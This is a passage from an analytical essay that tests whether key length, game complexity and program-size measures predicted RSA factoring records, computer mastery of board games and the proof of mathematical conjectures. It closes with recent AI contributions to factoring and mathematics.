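| RSA-260 | 260 | early 2013 | September 2026 | 13.6 years too early |
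| RSA-896 | 270 | early 2014 | September 2026 | 12.5 years too early |
| Any general 1024-bit number | 309 | early 2018 | none by December 2026 | at least 8.8 years too early |

The formula was accurate for ten years, and its forecast for RSA-768 was right to the month. Someone who tested it in 2010 would have had good reason to trust it, but the next record took ten more years and added only eight digits.

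Brent also calculated, more cautiously, that records would grow by three to four digits a year if circuit density kept doubling every 18 months and nobody improved the algorithm. Starting from 155 digits in August 1999, that gives between 236 and 263 digits for September 2026. The actual record was 270, while the fitted line gives 407. Leaving out future discoveries made the forecast too pessimistic for the first decade but far more accurate than the fitted line over the whole period.

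### The 1024-bit number

Cryptographers especially wanted to know when someone would factor a 1024-bit number, because many systems used keys of that size. Brent offered his date of 2018 "for what it is worth", and thought 1024-bit keys would stay secure for at least fifteen years unless someone discovered a completely new algorithm or built a practical quantum computer.

After factoring RSA-768, Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that a 1024-bit RSA number would be about a thousand times harder. RSA-768 had itself been several thousand times harder than a 512-bit number, and the step from 512 to 768 bits had taken a decade. They therefore thought it not unreasonable to expect an academic team to factor a 1024-bit RSA number within the next decade. More confidently, they ruled out success by an open academic effort within five years unless something dramatic happened in factoring. No academic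 team succeeded within the decade, so only the five-year forecast was right.

Cost estimates had also made the goal look close. In a 2002 draft, the designers of a special-purpose device called TWIRL estimated that a $10 million machine could do the sieving for a 1024-bit number in one year. They had extrapolated their settings from a 512-bit factorisation. In *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*, Lenstra, Tromer and colleagues checked these settings against numbers of the actual size and found them too optimistic. The designers then chose more realistic settings but also improved the device, so the estimated cost stayed about the same. None of the records in the table came from such a machine.

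The public record on 1 December 2026 was RSA-896, according to the tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which lists RSA-1024 as still unfactored. Another 270-digit number, RSA-270, was factored in November, but it is one bit shorter. Mathematicians have factored longer numbers with special properties. In 1995 Brent helped finish factoring a 1025-bit number, which was possible because all but one of its prime factors were fairly small. By 2012 others had factored 2^1061 − 1, whose regular form permits a faster version of the sieve. Neither achievement would help break an RSA key. The table also covers only public results, and Thomé regards the computing power of states as a much more concrete risk than quantum computers.

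### Why the records slowed down

A lack of new algorithms can't be the whole explanation. RSA-250 was factored ten years after RSA-768 and was about six times as hard by the run-time formula. If computing had kept getting cheaper at Brent's assumed rate, it would have become about a hundred times cheaper in that time, and a team with the same budget and algorithm could have factored a much harder number than RSA-250.

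Progress on the method hadn't stopped either. Thomé's evidence comes from the discrete logarithm problem, a relative of factoring that yields to almost the same algorithm. His team's 240-digit computation of 2019 should have been about 2.25 times harder than a 232-digit one from 2016. On identical hardware it took about 25 per cent less time, which makes it a threefold improvement from software and choice of settings alone. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, likewise found that factoring RSA-240 cost significantly less than earlier records had led them to expect. But threefold is only 1.6 bits. The change from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve brought more: Brent cites estimates of 5,000 MIPS-years for the 129-digit RSA-129 with the old method and 1,000 for the 130-digit RSA-130 with the new one. (A MIPS-year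 is the work of a machine that performs a million instructions a second for a year.)

In *Progress in general purpose factoring*, part of a project on forecasting AI, AI Impacts estimates that the computing used to set a factoring record grew about 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. It hardly grew after that. RSA-768 took 1,500 to 2,000 core-years, while RSA-250 took 2,700 according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) and about 2,900 according to Thomé. Thomé doubts that academics can go much further by gathering whatever computers they can get for free, and calls it a formidable amount of work "for just one paper or two". The RSA challenge, which offered cash prizes, had ended in 2007.

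Hardware played a part because, from the mid-2000s, chips gained cores while each core got faster only slowly. To benefit from cheaper computing, a team had to use many more cores or rewrite its software for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of operations in parallel.

The records of 2026 show how much this had held factoring back. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, published by Root.cz, describes how Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 by moving the number field sieve to GPUs with the help of AI coding agents. The algorithm did not change, but Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper. The factorization took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and the main computation took two weeks. Sixteen days after Lu factored RSA-260, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's model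 Claude and idle GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* puts the work at about 30 GPU-years.

A second forecast in Brent's paper had a similar outcome. The elliptic curve method finds a factor in a time that depends mainly on the size of that factor, and Brent fitted a similar line to the largest factors found with it. He expected 70 digits in 2010, and LORIA's list shows a 73-digit factor in March of that year. The record reached 83 digits in 2013, more than three years earlier than his line predicted. That was still the record on LORIA's list in January 2026, when the line gives 101 digits. The records for two different algorithms thus kept pace with the forecasts and then stalled within a few years of each other. A common cause, such as a loss of interest or a change in hardware, explains this more easily than a separate mathematical obstacle for each algorithm.

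The most likely explanation is therefore that people stopped increasing their effort just as further progress began to require more cores and new software. Brent's formula had no separate term for effort, so it worked as long as teams kept assembling larger collections of computers.

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. At Lu's cost per GPU-day, that would be about $28 million. The estimate leaves out differences between GPUs and the growing difficulty of the matrix step, so it could be well off. Still, it suggests that when a 1024-bit number will be factored now depends mainly on whether anyone wants to pay for it.

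Even a correct forecast of when a key will be factored may be too late, because attackers may break it earlier by another method. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports on an attack that forges RSA signatures without factoring. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, which most common uses of RSA don't provide. For a 1024-bit key, the researchers needed about 1,380 core-years, while factoring would take between 500,000 and 1,000,000. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* notes that the work has not yet been peer reviewed. Both articles give the saving as 15 bits, from 2^80 operations to 2^65, or a factor of about 33,000. The core-year figures imply a factor of only several hundred, so such bit counts are rough.

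Better algorithms also remain possible. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that rumours spread in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a factoring algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the number's length. Neither company has published such a result, and such an algorithm could still be too slow to break real keys.

### Two forecasts that were far too long

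In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of *Scientific American* with a message encrypted using a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. He quoted Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm known and the fastest computers of the day. In April 1994 a team led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129, using computing time that about 600 volunteers had contributed over eight months.

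Faster computers account for only a small part of this error. At a million steps a second, 40 quadrillion years is about 10^30 steps, or 100 bits of work, and assuming a faster machine would raise that figure. The factorisation took 5,000 MIPS-years, or about 57 bits. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would take 64 years to make up the 43-bit difference.

The famous estimate was wrong about the number of steps. A good estimate of the difficulty was available almost at once, even though the quadratic sieve, which the team used, didn't exist in 1977. Kleinjung and colleagues recount that Richard Schroeppel had analysed a related method in about 1976, and that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used his run-time formula in their 1978 paper on RSA. For 129 digits, this formula gives about 7 × 10^17 steps, or 59 bits, which is within a factor of five of the work actually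 done. One machine doing a million steps a second would take 23,000 years, so the famous estimate was about a trillion times too long.

Rivest's later puzzle, LCS35, left much less room for such a mistake. He designed it in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and meant it to take 35 years to solve. Solving it requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 616-digit number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed up the work. The only known shortcut is to factor the 616-digit number, which is far beyond any public factoring record.

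This meant Rivest had to forecast only how fast a single computer could square numbers. He started from 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, and assumed chips would become about 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034. Under these assumptions, someone who bought the fastest computer every year would finish after 35 years. In April 2019 the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot announced the solution, after running one core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A separate group using specially programmed chips finished a few weeks later, after only about two months of computing.

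Nobody found a shortcut, and both solvers carried out all 80 trillion squarings. Rivest's forecast was wrong about the time per squaring. Fabrot's computer must have averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, whereas Rivest's assumptions give roughly 60,000 for those years. Rivest overestimated clock speeds, which he expected to reach 10 gigahertz by 2012 but which stalled at less than half of that. However, better software and processors that multiply longer numbers at once reduced the clock ticks needed for each squaring by much more than he had allowed for. Overall, his speed was too low by a factor of about twelve, or 3.6 bits. That brought the solution forward by some fifteen years, because he had assumed that speeds would double only about once a decade after 2012.

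## Did the complexity of games predict when computers would master them?

The rules of a board game, like the length of a cipher key, determine how much there is to search. Game researchers have used that amount to estimate how hard each game is for a computer. In 1990 and 2002, they published forecasts of which games computers would master within about a decade.

In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) distinguishes two measures of a game's complexity. The first, state-space complexity, is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Because the players take turns, only 6,046 of these have a possible number of crosses and noughts. Excluding those in which someone played on after a completed row reduces the count to 5,478.

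Game-tree complexity is the number of final positions in a search tree deep enough to settle the outcome. Most games of tic-tac-toe last nine moves, with nine choices for the first, eight for the second and so on, so Allis estimates 9! = 362,880 final positions. This is much larger than the number of distinct positions in the game because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

For larger games, researchers have to estimate both the size of the game tree and the number of possible positions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both players, so the tree has about 35^80, or 10^123, final positions. Go has about 250 moves per turn and 150 turns, which gives 10^360. Estimates of the number of possible positions can differ widely. Allis thought that chess had about 10^50, while others had suggested 10^43, a difference of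 23 bits.

### Solving a game and beating its best players

Solving a game means establishing whether perfect play by both sides leads to a draw or a win for one of them. Allis calls a game weakly solved if someone has found a strategy that guarantees this result from the starting position, and strongly solved if the best play is known from every legal position. A game is ultra-weakly solved if only the result is known. Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, has been ultra-weakly solved since 1949, when John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy to win, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, and since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have one. The proof requires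 no search, but it doesn't show how to win.

Beating the best human player is a different task from solving a game, because the program only has to make fewer mistakes than the person. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, explains that a playing program can examine a few promising moves for each side. To solve a game, a program must consider every move by the losing side, however bad.

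*Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2018) lists estimates of both kinds of complexity, and the table gives them for five games. The fourth column is a rough calculation of when computers could list every position and work out its result. It starts from Allis's limit of 10^11 positions for 1994 and doubles it every two years, to match the limit of about 10^13 that Hsu gives from 2007.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Every position listed | Solved | Best players overtaken |
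|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | 2060 | 2007 | 1994 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 2110 | 2023 (claimed) | by 1994 |
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | 2230 | no | 1997 |
| Go-Moku | 10^105 | 10^70 | 2620 | 1992 | 1992, moving first |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | 3060 | no | 2016 |

The calculation works for awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Awari has about 889 billion positions, which gives a predicted date of 2000. Romein and Bal solved it in 2002 by listing all the positions on 144 processors. The predicted date is half a century too late for checkers and more than six centuries too late for Go-Moku. The calculation does not help predict when programs would beat human champions, since they overtook the best chess and Go players long before anyone could list all the positions in those games.

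### The forecasts for 2000

In 1990 Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg forecast how well programs would play fifteen games in 2000. They sorted the games into five categories: solved, better than the world champion, equal to the world champion, grandmaster and amateur. Hsu describes grandmaster level as good enough to beat most human players.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Grade |
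|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | solved | solved in 1988 | right, and already known |
| Qubic (4 × 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe) | solved | solved in 1980 | right, but already solved |
| Go-Moku | solved | solved in 1992 | right |
| Nine men's morris | solved | solved in 1993 | right |
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | two years too early |
| Checkers | above champion | the program Chinook took the title in 1994 | right |
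| Othello | above champion | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 | right |
| Renju (Go-Moku with extra restrictions) | above champion | solved in 2000 without the tournament opening rules | too cautious for this version |
| Scrabble | above champion | near champion level by 1994 | unclear |
| Backgammon | above champion | lost 40–39 to a former champion by 1994 | unclear |
| Chess | level with champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | right |
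| Draughts (10 × 10 checkers) | level with champion | about 40th in the world in 1994 | unclear |
| Chinese chess | grandmaster | professional 7-dan by 2007 | unclear |
| Bridge | grandmaster | amateur level in 1994 | probably too early |
| Go | amateur | still amateur level | right |

Eight of the forecasts were right, but some were easy. Programs had been playing Othello at the champion's level since 1980, and Allis admits that in 1990 he and his colleagues didn't know that someone had already solved qubic. Chinook's title was less decisive than a won match, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws. Still, the chess forecast was good. As late as 1994, the best program ranked between 100th and 150th in the world, and some people expected the human champion to hold out for decades.

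Allis's comments on each game suggest that he used complexity mainly to decide which games could be solved. He ruled out listing every position of Othello or checkers because there were too many. To predict playing strength, he relied on existing programs' results and on how much work people were putting into them. Chinese chess has about as many positions as chess, but he placed it a level lower because fewer researchers were working on it. He expected awari to take several more years only because solving it wasn't a high priority.

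### The forecasts for 2010

van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed the games solved so far and made new forecasts, which Hsu reproduces. The table grades those with a clear record.

| Game | Forecast for 2010 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | right |
| Checkers | solved | solved in 2007 | right |
| Othello | solved | solution claimed in 2023 | 13 years too early |
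| Chess | above champion | programs beat the reigning champion in 1997 and 2006 | right |
| Chinese chess | level with champion | professional 7-dan from 2007 | close |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | grandmaster | beat a women's professional in 2010 | right |
| Go | amateur | amateur 1-dan in 2010 | right |

They also expected programs to surpass the champions in draughts, Scrabble and backgammon, to match them in Hex, Amazons and 9 × 9 Go, and to reach grandmaster level in bridge. These forecasts are harder to grade because luck, frequent draws or a shortage of specialised human players makes it unclear how a program compares with a champion.

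Van den Herik and colleagues concluded in their survey that decision complexity matters more than the number of positions in determining whether people can solve a game. Decision complexity is the size of the smallest tree that proves the result. This tree can be much smaller than the full one. In an example from Allis, White has 30 legal moves, and Black has 20 replies to each, at least one of which is checkmate. The full tree has 600 final positions, but a proof that Black wins needs only one mating reply to each of White's moves, which leaves 30.

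They also matched games to methods. Listing positions suits games that have few of them, while expert knowledge and selective search suit games with a low decision complexity. They saw no current method that could solve a game with both many positions and a high decision complexity. This classification doesn't produce dates, so the forecasters still had to judge how quickly people would make progress. Forecasts for Othello show how much this judgement could vary. In 1994 Allis considered the chance of a solution in the near future extremely remote, and thought one might come in the following decades only if someone found a new structure in the game. The 2002 survey expected a solution by 2010, although the game's complexity hadn't changed.

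The conclusion about decision complexity is roughly right. No one has fully solved any game in Hsu's list whose estimated tree exceeds 10^70. These games include chess, shogi, Go and Hex on an 11 × 11 board. The number of positions doesn't separate solved games from unsolved ones, since Go-Moku has been solved and has far more positions than chess.

Neither the estimated size of a game's tree nor its number of positions predicted the order in which people solved the games. For qubic, connect-four, Go-Moku, nine men's morris, awari, checkers and Othello, the rank correlation with the date of solution is only 0.14 for tree size and −0.21 for number of positions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Seven games are a small sample, and researchers worked much harder on some than on others, but a forecaster who relied on either ranking would have done little better than chance.

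### How threats shortened the search for Go-Moku

In Go-Moku, two players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. A player with four in a row threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has to block. The attacker can keep making threats, leaving the defender almost no choice of moves, until two threats appear together and the defender can block only one.

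Allis's program, Victoria, used these threats to discard most of the tree. It first looked for a sequence of threats with which Black would win if White passed. If it found one, White's real move had to interfere with that sequence, because any other move would lose. In one position, this left only 35 squares to consider. The program then tried White's moves on these squares one at a time, and often found another winning sequence that ruled out more of them. In the end, only 19 of the 35 needed a deeper search. Black's moves needed even less work, because one winning move at each turn is enough for a proof, and Victoria tried at most ten.

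The program searched 5.3 million positions in its main tree, using 11.9 days of processor time on workstations that were slow by the standards of a few years later. The proof contains 138,790 positions. Allis had chosen several hundred of Black's moves by hand, partly from a book on the game.

These figures are tiny compared with a tree of 10^70. Part of the difference would arise in any game, because a proof that one side wins has to cover all the loser's moves but only one move by the winner at each turn. With ideal guesses about which moves to try first, this reduces the search to roughly the square root of the tree, here 10^35. That is still about 116 bits, compared with only 22 bits for 5.3 million positions. The 5.3 million leaves out some of the program's work, since it also ran ten to twenty separate threat searches for each position it expanded. Counting all of these brings the total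 to about 130 million at most, or 27 bits.

Heule and Rothkrantz argue in *Solving games* that people can solve a game if the available techniques can reduce its proof to a manageable size. Qubic has more positions and a larger tree than awari, but Oren Patashnik solved it 22 years earlier with a proof of only 2,929 positions. Qubic has 192 symmetries, which reduce the nearly 250,000 ways to play the first three moves to seven. Awari has a single symmetry and no threats comparable to qubic's, so its proof had to include all 889 billion positions.

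Proof size explains the order in which these games were solved better than the standard measures do, but researchers usually learn a game's proof size only by solving it. Heule and Rothkrantz concede that it takes time and effort to find out which techniques apply and how much they help. But they correctly expected checkers to be solved early, because they could see that a suitable technique was already working.

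### Checkers, Othello and chess

Pieces leave the board during a game of checkers, so the number of possible positions falls as the game goes on. Jonathan Schaeffer's team therefore calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, working backwards from finished games, and then searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in this database. In 2007 they announced that perfect play leads to a draw. In *Best Play in Fanorona Leads to Draw*, Schadd, Winands and colleagues used a similar combination to solve Madagascar's national game, which is about as complex as checkers. Müller dates this solution to 2007 as well. Similar complexity may therefore help predict when two games will be solved if the same method works on both, though a single pair is thin evidence.

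An Othello board fills up during play, so there is no small set of endings to calculate in advance. Hiroki Takizawa's 2023 preprint, which Müller counts as a solution, instead used a strong evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead. Takizawa applied it to all the positions with 50 empty squares and selected 2,587 that would together prove a draw if each had the expected result. Searches from these positions led to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which an existing Othello program solved on three supercomputers. The whole proof required searching about 10^18 positions, far fewer than 10^29, the square root of the size of Othello's game tree. A good evaluation function can guide a solver towards a short proof, even though its estimates aren't proof themselves.

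Chess remains unsolved. Databases give the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, and work on eight was under way when Müller wrote, but a game starts with 32. One could try to forecast a solution from Othello, where Takizawa searched about one position for every 10^10 that exist. The same reduction in chess would leave 10^36 positions to search, 10^18 times as many as in Othello. If computing power doubles every two years, that would take about 120 years. If the exponent instead shrinks by the same proportion as it did in Othello, from 46 to about 30, it would take about 80 years. There is no particular reason to expect either reduction, and one good idea like the use of threats in Go-Moku could make both estimates far too long.

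### Go

In 1994 the best Go programs played like weak club members. Allis attributed this to poor pattern recognition as well as the size of the game. Strong human players use patterns to narrow roughly 250 legal moves to a few, and to judge groups of stones. Chess and checkers programs could make up for missing patterns by searching deeper, but Go programs couldn't. According to Allis, a beginner could beat the best program after a few hundred games. He concluded that the main obstacle was that programs couldn't learn from experience, and expected people to stay ahead for at least another decade.

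The forecasts of amateur level for 2000 and 2010 were both right, but neither predicted when a program would beat the champion. In a 2004 editorial in the ICGA Journal, van den Herik expected slow progress in chess and its relatives until at least 2010, and "for Go even longer".

Between 2004 and 2012, Go programs improved quickly using Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program judges a position by playing many partly random games from it, rather than by using a hand-written formula, and explores the moves that lead to the most wins. A program beat a professional with a handicap of eight stones in 2008, and another did so with four in 2012. A straight line through these two results reaches an even game in 2016, when a program did beat one of the best players. This is partly a coincidence, because the opponents differed and Hsu saw no major breakthrough after 2012. In *Games solved*, Hsu (2013)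 still described Go as work in progress. But the handicap at least measured playing strength, which was changing, while the complexity of Go stayed the same.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. One network suggested plausible moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. The program could therefore search only a few lines of play and stop long before the end of the game. A search that considered three moves at each of twenty turns, for example, would cover about 3.5 billion lines, compared with 10^360 in the full tree. Through training, AlphaGo gained the experience that Allis had found missing, and playing well no longer depended on the size of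 the full tree.

Go is not solved in Allis's sense, although Hsu's list of results labels it "solved" after these matches. The largest square board solved by 2023 was 5 × 5, and Müller named 6 × 6 as a challenge for the near future. A 6 × 6 board has at most 3^36, or about 10^17, arrangements of stones, far fewer than the full board on which AlphaGo beat the champions. Neural networks have helped much less with solving than with playing, because they are slow to evaluate each position and a proof still has to deal with huge numbers of moves that no good player would make.

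## Does information content predict when mathematical conjectures are proved?

The rules of a game limit how many positions a program has to search, but nothing similar limits the search for a proof of a conjecture, which can have any length and may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Calude, Calude and Dinneen, in *A New Measure of the Difficulty of Problems* (2006), proposed measuring a computer program that looks for a counterexample. People can write such a program before they find a proof.

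The measure covers statements of the form "every whole number has property P", where a computer can check the property for any given number. A program can test such a statement by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stopping at the first exception, so the statement is true if and only if the program never stops. The statement's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program in a fixed language. As with Kolmogorov complexity, no program can compute this length in general, so the published figures are only upper bounds.

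### A program for Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can search for a counterexample.

1. Start with the even number 4.
2. Try to split it into two primes, with 2 as the first part.
3. Check whether the first part is prime by trying possible divisors. If it is, subtract it from the even number and check the remainder in the same way.
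4. If both parts are prime, move on to the next even number and return to step 2.
5. If not, raise the first part by one and return to step 3. If the first part reaches the even number itself, stop, because the conjecture is false.

The language has five kinds of instruction, which store a number, add to it, jump to another line if two numbers are equal, read a bit of input, and halt. It has no instruction for subtraction or division, so the program does both by counting. Adding 1 to the most frequently used number takes nine bits of code, and halting takes three. *The Complexity of Proving Chaoticity and the Church-Turing Thesis* (Calude, Calude and Svozil, 2010) lists a complete Goldbach program with 39 instructions and 540 bits.

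The table shows the bounds that Calude and Calude give in *Evaluating the Complexity of Mathematical Problems* (2010) for six statements. Their Goldbach program was longer.

| Statement | Meaning | Bits | Posed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre's conjecture | A prime lies between any two consecutive squares | 416 | about 1800 | open |
| Fermat's last theorem | *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is above 2 | 738 | 1637 | 1995 |
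| Goldbach's conjecture | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | 756 | 1742 | open |
| Dyson's conjecture | No power of two, written backwards, is a power of five | 1,067 | 2005 | open |
| Riemann hypothesis | All non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½ | 2,741 | 1859 | open |
| Four colour theorem | Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbours differ | 3,289 | 1852 | 1976 |

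The four colour theorem has the longest program in the table, yet its proof took only 124 years. Fermat's last theorem took 358 years, and the conjectures of Legendre, Goldbach and Riemann have all been open for more than 124. These four comparisons with the four colour theorem are the only ones in the table we can check so far, and program length predicts the wrong order in all of them. Because they all involve the same theorem, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

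The ranking isn't firm either, because it depends on the program and the language used. An earlier program for Dyson's conjecture took 3,928 bits, enough to rank the conjecture above the four colour theorem, but Calude and Calude then wrote one about a quarter as long. Calude and Calude (2013), in *Algorithmic Complexity of Mathematical Problems*, report that switching between minimal languages changes a statement's complexity by less than 1,024 bits. The difference between two statements could therefore shift by nearly 2,048 bits, more than the 1,985 that separate Goldbach's conjecture from the Riemann hypothesis.

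### Why a short question can need a long proof

To predict when a problem will be solved using the search rule, a forecaster needs to know how many bits are still missing. The Goldbach program's 540 bits describe the question, and none of them are missing, since anyone can copy them. The program for Fermat's last theorem would fit into 93 bytes, while Andrew Wiles's main paper on the proof is 109 pages long and relies on a theory of elliptic curves that the program does not contain.

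No computable formula can turn the length of a provable statement into a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could determine whether any given program halts by searching all proofs up to the limit for a proof that it does. Every program that halts has such a proof, because a record of its run proves that it halts, so if the search found none, the program would run forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

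Some theorems with long programs have easy proofs. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proved that a number can be split into odd parts in as many ways as into parts that all differ (three ways each for 5). The proof takes a few lines, but Calude and Calude's overview puts the theorem in the same class as the Riemann hypothesis, with programs of up to 3,072 bits. The overview also describes an extended measure for problems that a single counterexample can't refute. Under that measure, P versus NP is in the same class as Goodstein's theorem, which mathematicians can prove "rather easily" with strong enough axioms.

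A proof can also make the original measure meaningless. Once a statement is proved, any program that runs forever is equivalent to it, and the shortest such program in this language has 14 bits. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), which measures statements by the size of a simple abstract computer, notes that Fermat's last theorem and the four colour theorem now have the lowest possible complexity, 1. Calude and Calude avoid this by admitting only programs that "genuinely" search for a counterexample, but they don't define that condition formally.

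They did not present the measure as a way to predict dates. Their overview states that knowing an open problem's complexity does not show how to solve it, and that their ranking may contradict mathematicians' experience. They come closest to forecasting in a question, credited to Dinneen, about Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. The first *n* bits of Omega contain enough information to determine whether each program of up to *n* bits halts. Researchers had computed 40 bits for an earlier version of the language. Dinneen asked whether such figures could indirectly show how far we are from solving the Riemann hypothesis.

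It is hard to see how the first 540 bits of Chaitin's number could help predict when Goldbach's conjecture will be settled. Working out those bits would itself settle the conjecture, so nobody can do it in time to make the prediction. Even someone who was given the bits would have trouble using them. In the interview *Could Chaitin's Number Prove Goldbach's Conjecture At Last?*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin says that the obvious method has a running time "worse than super exponential".

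### How long conjectures last

Some forecasters ignore a conjecture's content and consider only how long other conjectures took to prove. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used this approach in *New Scientist* to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. Based on how long 18 solved problems had remained open, they estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that it would be solved by 2024.

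Counting only solved problems underestimates how long conjectures take to prove. A table in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes four conjectures proved between 1962 and 1973, which had been open for 8, 24, 60 and 78 years, an average of 42.5. Including conjectures from the same period that are still open would raise that average, but nobody yet knows by how much.

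Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore included open problems. They found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, which means an average wait of 100 years. AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.6 per cent a year.

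With a constant rate *r*, the chance of a solution within *y* years is 1 − e^(−*ry*). A typical conjecture on these lists has a 9.5 per cent chance of being solved within ten years at Hisano and Sornette's rate, and a 5.8 per cent chance at Bergal's. Within fifty years, the chances are 39 and 26 per cent respectively. A constant rate also means that a conjecture that has been open for three centuries is as likely to be solved in the next ten years as a new one.

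The data are too limited to show that a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved. Hisano and Sornette found that a lognormal distribution, in which the yearly chance changes with age, fitted about as well as a model in which it stays constant. With their lognormal parameters, a conjecture has about an 11 per cent chance of being solved within the next ten years if it is 20 years old, 8 per cent at 100 years and 5 per cent at 300.

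Wikipedia's lists also favour conjectures that became famous, often because they resisted proof for a long time. Those settled within a few years are mostly forgotten. Hisano and Sornette found signs that many conjectures were missing, and left out waits of less than 20 years to reduce the distortion. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The number of new conjectures also grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most are recent and have had little time to be solved. Hisano and Sornette judged that the data don't allow a meaningful conclusion about the true distribution of waits.

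Listing conjectures when they first appear would avoid the bias towards famous ones. One such list, dlscience's OpenConjecture, has 890 unproved conjectures from recent papers, but it is too new to include long waits for a proof. The language model GPT-5.4 has already produced candidate proofs for a number of them, but only some of these proofs are in a form that a computer can check.

Despite their doubts, Hisano and Sornette offered a best guess of 41 per cent for a solution to P versus NP by 2024. The figure looks far too high for their own model. It matches the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971, when P versus NP was posed, is solved within 53 years. But by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. Over the remaining twelve, a rate of 1 per cent a year gives a chance of 11 per cent, or 13 per cent if the rate grows by 2 per cent a year, in line with the number of mathematicians.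 The problem was still open at the end of 2024, as one would expect from the corrected figure, although a single outcome can't show which forecast was better.

### What AI has changed

Both datasets cover a period when people did nearly all the proving. Language models began to contribute in 2025, mostly on problems that had received little attention. Many of these were among the more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, most of the early help was searching the literature, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

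Mathematicians take some of the results of 2026 much more seriously. The table shows how far others can rely on the main ones.

| Announced | Result | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane | A later project wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs |
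| 19 July | Levent Alpöge presents a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, about when systems of polynomials can be inverted, and credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | The example is explicit, so anyone can check it by calculation |
| 1 August | OpenAI reports ten results by its model Astra | The company's own claim; the same model wrote the formal versions |
| 1 September | Epoch AI reports that Astra settled five selected Erdős problems | Every solution passed an independent proof checker |
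| October | OpenAI releases more than 700 proofs | Many have Lean versions; the others still need independent checking |

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems. Progress short of a solution would not count in the survival data.

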